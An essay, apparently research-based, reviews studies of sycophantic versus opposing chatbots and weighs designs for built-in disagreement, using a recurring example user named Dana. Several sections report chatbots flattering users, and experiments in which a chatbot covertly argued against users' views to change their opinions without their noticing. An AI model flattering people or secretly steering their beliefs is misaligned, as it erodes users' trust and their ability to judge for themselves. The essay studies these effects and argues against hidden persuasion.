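That experiment may find that an opposing chatbot with facts makes people less sure of claims they had got wrong, but the researchers would have paid them to finish the conversation. Dana isn't being paid, so she can turn off a devil's advocate mode after its second objection, or never look for the setting. Even if she hears it out, she may be just as sure about the bus lane a month later.

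### Enjoying one chatbot and thinking harder with another

In *Does AI encourage lax thinking*, Hall and Hart (2026) asked 438 people to pick a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with an agreeing, an opposing or a default chatbot. The blogger Jason Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that people who talked to the agreeing chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the opposing one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeing one, so a company that makes its chatbot oppose users may be taking away something they already enjoy.

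Longer replies don't necessarily mean people were reconsidering. Someone who hears that she was wrong to stop calling her boyfriend has more to explain than someone who hears that she was right. In Nemeth's first experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate also wrote more thoughts, but in defence of what they already believed. As Lee points out, Hall and Hart measured engagement, not whether anyone made a better decision.

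Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people describe a personal problem and discuss it for three turns each with an agreeing, a balanced and an opposing chatbot, labelled only as Models A, B and C. They then asked which one people would most want to keep talking to, and 54.6% picked the agreeing chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the opposing chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective.

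A majority in the choice experiment preferred agreement, as Rathje and colleagues' participants did. Cheng and colleagues, whose participants also trusted the agreeing chatbots more, warn that this preference creates "perverse incentives for sycophancy to persist" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). But 45% of people in the choice experiment wanted one of the other two chatbots, even for a personal problem, when one might expect people to want sympathy most. That is a large minority, but they chose after only three turns, and tolerating such a chatbot for a year would be much harder.

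### When agreement sounds insincere

People don't like every kind of agreement, either. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) tested a chatbot's stance and tone separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o for about six minutes. The chatbot asked half of them for their opinion and then argued for it, while it kept giving the rest both sides. Within each half, it either praised the user or kept to a plain, professional style.

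| What the chatbot did | How authentic it seemed (1 to 7) | People whose view stayed put or strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user and took their side | 3.55 | 67.9% |
| Praised the user and gave both sides | 4.03 | 60.4% |
| Spoke plainly and took their side | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Spoke plainly and gave both sides | 3.71 | 57.1% |

Praise made the chatbot's agreement seem fake, and 26 participants complained that it was too agreeable. Without the praise, people could mistake agreement for an honest judgment. One man thought the chatbot had sided with him because he was making good points, but it had instructions to side with everyone. People who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more.

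The last column is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes people whose opinion didn't move at all. Sun and Wang found no significant change in attitudes overall, and they did not test an opposing chatbot. Still, their results, like Cheng and colleagues' findings on tone, suggest that a chatbot can be friendly when it gives Dana bad news. One participant liked that the chatbot "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints".

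The results also give a reason to distrust settings that change only a chatbot's tone. If Dana chose a "professional" style to avoid flattery, but the chatbot kept agreeing with her just as often, she would no longer see the flattery that had made her suspicious.

### An option, a default or a trigger

A company could make disagreement an optional mode, build it into the default chatbot, or trigger it when a conversation turns one-sided.

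Users who turn on an optional disagreement mode know what they are getting. But Dana would have to suspect she was too sure of herself before turning it on, and people who suspect that are probably not the most overconfident. A default mode reaches people who would never look for the setting, but it has to be mild enough that they don't turn it off or switch to another company's chatbot. A triggered mode would stay off while Dana asked about recipes and turn on when the chatbot's last ten points had all blamed the bus lane and she wanted help with a letter to the council.

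Suppose each design lowers people's certainty by a fixed number of points in conversations where it is active and has no effect in the rest. Its average effect across all conversations is then that number multiplied by the share of conversations where it is active.

| Design | Fall in certainty where active | Share of conversations | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optional mode | 6 points | 4% | 0.24 points |
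| Weak default | 1 point | 85% | 0.85 points |
| Trigger | 4 points | 15% | 0.60 points |

The optional mode is six times as strong as the default but has less than a third of its average effect. To match the default's average effect, it would have to be active in about 14% of conversations (0.85 divided by 6). If the people who turned it on were already fairly open-minded and moved only three points, that share would rise to 28%.

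However, the averages don't show which conversations are affected. The default has a small effect on nearly every conversation, including many in which people have good reason to be sure, while the trigger affects only conversations that look one-sided. If most of the harm happens in those, the trigger's average effect of 0.60 points could prevent more harm than the default's 0.85.

That depends on how well the trigger works. Suppose a belief is hardening without good evidence in 50 of every 1,000 conversations. A trigger that catches 40 of those and also fires in 110 of the other 950 is active in 15% of conversations, as in the table. Nearly three-quarters of its interruptions would go to people who didn't need one, so an interruption should do little harm when it's mistaken. A question about what else could have closed the shops would take Dana a few seconds if she had already checked,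 whereas three paragraphs of counterargument might talk her out of a correct belief.

Monitoring the chatbot's replies would be easier than guessing Dana's state of mind. A developer could count how many considerations the chatbot had raised on each side, and add one to the side with fewer when the count became lopsided. Long conversations need the most monitoring. Researchers at Penn State and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who followed 38 people's everyday chatbot use for two weeks, say that a chatbot that stores details about its user can become more likely to agree as a conversation goes on.

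A trigger could also depend on what is at stake. A chatbot could reasonably ask one more question before helping with a resignation letter than before booking a restaurant. In a South Korean survey that Lee cites, 44.1% of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of those said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner.

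The closest thing to a tested trigger is Córdova and colleagues' chatbot, which objected when groups agreed too quickly, but nobody used it alone.

### What developers ask for and what they offer

Developers' published rules come closest to a mild default. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to act as a firm sounding board when someone asks for criticism, and not to change their position just to agree with the user. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks for balanced information on genuinely contested questions and warns against false balance. Neither company asks its models to oppose users routinely. Under these rules, Dana's chatbot should tell her that the evidence about the bus lane is thin, if it is, but needn't argue for the bus lane.

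Stated rules don't guarantee behaviour. OpenAI had to withdraw its sycophantic update two months after that version of the Model Spec appeared. Users who want more disagreement mostly have to ask for it themselves. LaMontagne writes in *AI Sycophancy* that some developers have begun to offer a choice of personalities, but that users still have to do much of the adjusting through their prompts. Raphaël Raux, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told her that developers reveal little about how they adjust sycophancy or whether the adjustments help. Microsoft's Real Talk changed more than the chatbot's tone, but Microsoft did not keep it as a separate mode. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that style options will be enough, because most of their participants chose agreement even after trying the alternatives.

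Some fixes would not require the user to choose them. *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, tested rewording a user's statement as a question before the model answers it, which reduced sycophancy. If Dana writes that the bus lane closed the shops, the model would answer as though she had asked whether it did. A practical advantage is that Dana would see nothing to switch off. The rewording also doesn't commit the chatbot to either side, so the answer would still be yes if the evidence supported her.

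A second fix is to tell the model not to reinforce a belief merely to please the user. Lorenzo De La Rosa and Vijay Madisetti of Georgia Tech tested this on eight models in 1,280 conversations with a simulated user who held delusional beliefs, based on 16 clinical scenarios. The instruction cut replies that affirmed the delusion by 73.8%, according to Lee. When the models also had to check their answers before sending them, the cut was 77%.

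A real person who no longer gets agreement may rephrase the question, start a new chat or move to another chatbot. The experiment's simulated users do this only if their script calls for it. They also have no beliefs that could weaken, so the experiment shows only that the replies improved. The researchers say they haven't shown that the method prevents harm to real people.

The size of the improvement may also depend on how researchers access the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* describes 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, some through the programming interface that researchers normally use for automated tests and others through the public chat interface. Results differed greatly between the two interfaces, so a developer would need to repeat the Georgia Tech test in the product itself.

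### Eight weeks of quiet disagreement

Mild disagreement by default is worth having only if its small effects add up or at least last. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something similar with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Their chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

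In the invented example, the weak default had the larger overall effect because nearly everyone had it. With these figures, its effect could easily be smaller. If just over one user in 20 agreed to a single open conversation, average opinion would move further than it would after eight weeks of quiet argument with everybody (1 divided by 21 is about 5%). But the open conversation's effect would probably shrink with time. If it faded as fast as the effect Hackenburg and colleagues measured, 21 points would become about three, and about one user in three would have to agree, assuming that the quiet effect didn't fade as well.

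The covert chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up, while the open one discussed only the policy. Hidden disagreement could therefore have had a weaker effect either because people didn't notice it or because they encountered less of it.

A small experiment in Hong Kong suggests that the dose matters more. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that secretly argued against their rating. It argued for leniency if they had rated the act above five and for strictness if they had rated it below five. They discussed another four cases with a chatbot that avoided the moral question.

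| Cases discussed | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot avoided the moral question | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

On average, both sets of judgements moved towards the middle of the scale and stayed there. Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing over the two weeks, but the later ratings didn't differ significantly from those straight after the conversation. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them.

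Extreme answers usually drift towards milder ones, which could also explain the result. The comparison with the other chatbot doesn't rule this out, because those cases mixed high and low ratings, whose drift would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that do rule it out. Their sample is still very small, particularly for the cases in which the chatbot argued for strictness.

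If the result is right, hidden disagreement can work when the whole conversation is about the judgement in question, but probably not as an occasional aside. A chatbot with built-in disagreement is therefore likely to have more effect by discussing the bus lane properly once, when Dana is about to act, than by adding a "that said" to the end of every answer.

It also leaves little practical reason to hide the disagreement. The most effective version in Velez and colleagues' experiment was open about its aim, and in *Just the Facts* a warning made no clear difference to people with conspiracy beliefs. Dana can make sensible use of an objection if she knows why the chatbot raised it. If she found out that it had been trying to change her mind for two months without telling her, she would have good reason to stop trusting it about everything else.

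The weak effect of eight weeks of occasional opposition is also reassuring, because occasional agreement over the same period may not harden opinions much either. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people's certainty stayed flat or declined slightly from session to session, even with the agreeing chatbot, but their sense that the chatbot understood them grew.

### Which changes last

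Almost all the effects in Kim and colleagues' study had disappeared after a month, and most of America in One Room's effects on participants had disappeared after ten months. The fall in conspiracy beliefs lasted at least two months, and the Hong Kong judgements lasted at least two weeks.

One possible reason is what people hear afterwards. The participants in Hong Kong probably never heard about that manager again, while a Democrat who has warmed to Republicans goes back to news and friends that give her reasons to like them less. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a single good conversation might not have a lasting effect on Dana, who walks past the empty shops every day and has neighbours who blame the bus lane. She might need a follow-up when the council's records arrive.

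### What a long trial would need to measure

A trial could randomly assign people to an optional mode, a mild default, a trigger or an ordinary chatbot for several months. The ordinary chatbot is essential because people change simply by using one. A trial that only compared their answers before and after could mistake those changes for an effect of disagreement. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. They found that changes in how close and how useful it seemed came mainly from repeated use and less from personalisation.

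The researchers would have to follow the same beliefs throughout the trial. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people picked from 16 kinds of topic for each session, and the chatbot forgot every conversation afterwards. Their flat certainty scores can't show what happens when Dana returns to the bus lane twelve times and the chatbot remembers what she said. The trial should keep the memory on and check whether the chatbot becomes more agreeable over the weeks.

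Participants must also be free to leave. In the same experiment, 84.3% of the people with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, but they earned a $10 bonus for finishing. Dropout did not differ significantly between chatbots. A realistic trial would let people switch the disagreement off, use a competitor's chatbot, or stop raising subjects on which they expect an argument, and would record each choice. The main comparison should again include everyone, even those who avoid the disagreement. Otherwise, the result for the opposing chatbot would be based on the opinions of the few people who enjoy being opposed.

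Such a trial needs many more people if few of them use the feature. Detecting a two-point difference took about 760 people per group in the earlier calculation. If only half the participants use the feature, the average difference falls to one point and the trial needs four times as many people, about 3,000 per group. If a tenth use it, the trial needs 100 times as many, or 76,000 per group. A university would struggle to recruit that many people, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could. OpenAI has already collaborated on a month-long experiment with daily use, described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). The researchers ran it partly because their earlier experiments had asked people for their preferences straight after a conversation, when it is hard to tell a fresh impression from a lasting change.

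For the same reason, the last survey should come at least a month after people stop using the feature, and should look unrelated to it. It should measure the same things as the shorter experiment on opposing chatbots. The researchers should also count how many people became almost certain of something false, since a few such cases would not show up in an average.

Finally, they could test people on an unfamiliar question without the chatbot. After three months of hearing "What else could explain it?", someone may have started to ask it herself, or may now rely on the chatbot to ask. The second possibility is worth checking because Rani and colleagues' participants judged news less accurately on their own after a month of help. The researchers might tell Dana that a library in another town closed a week after its car park began charging, and see whether she asks when the library's budget was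 cut.
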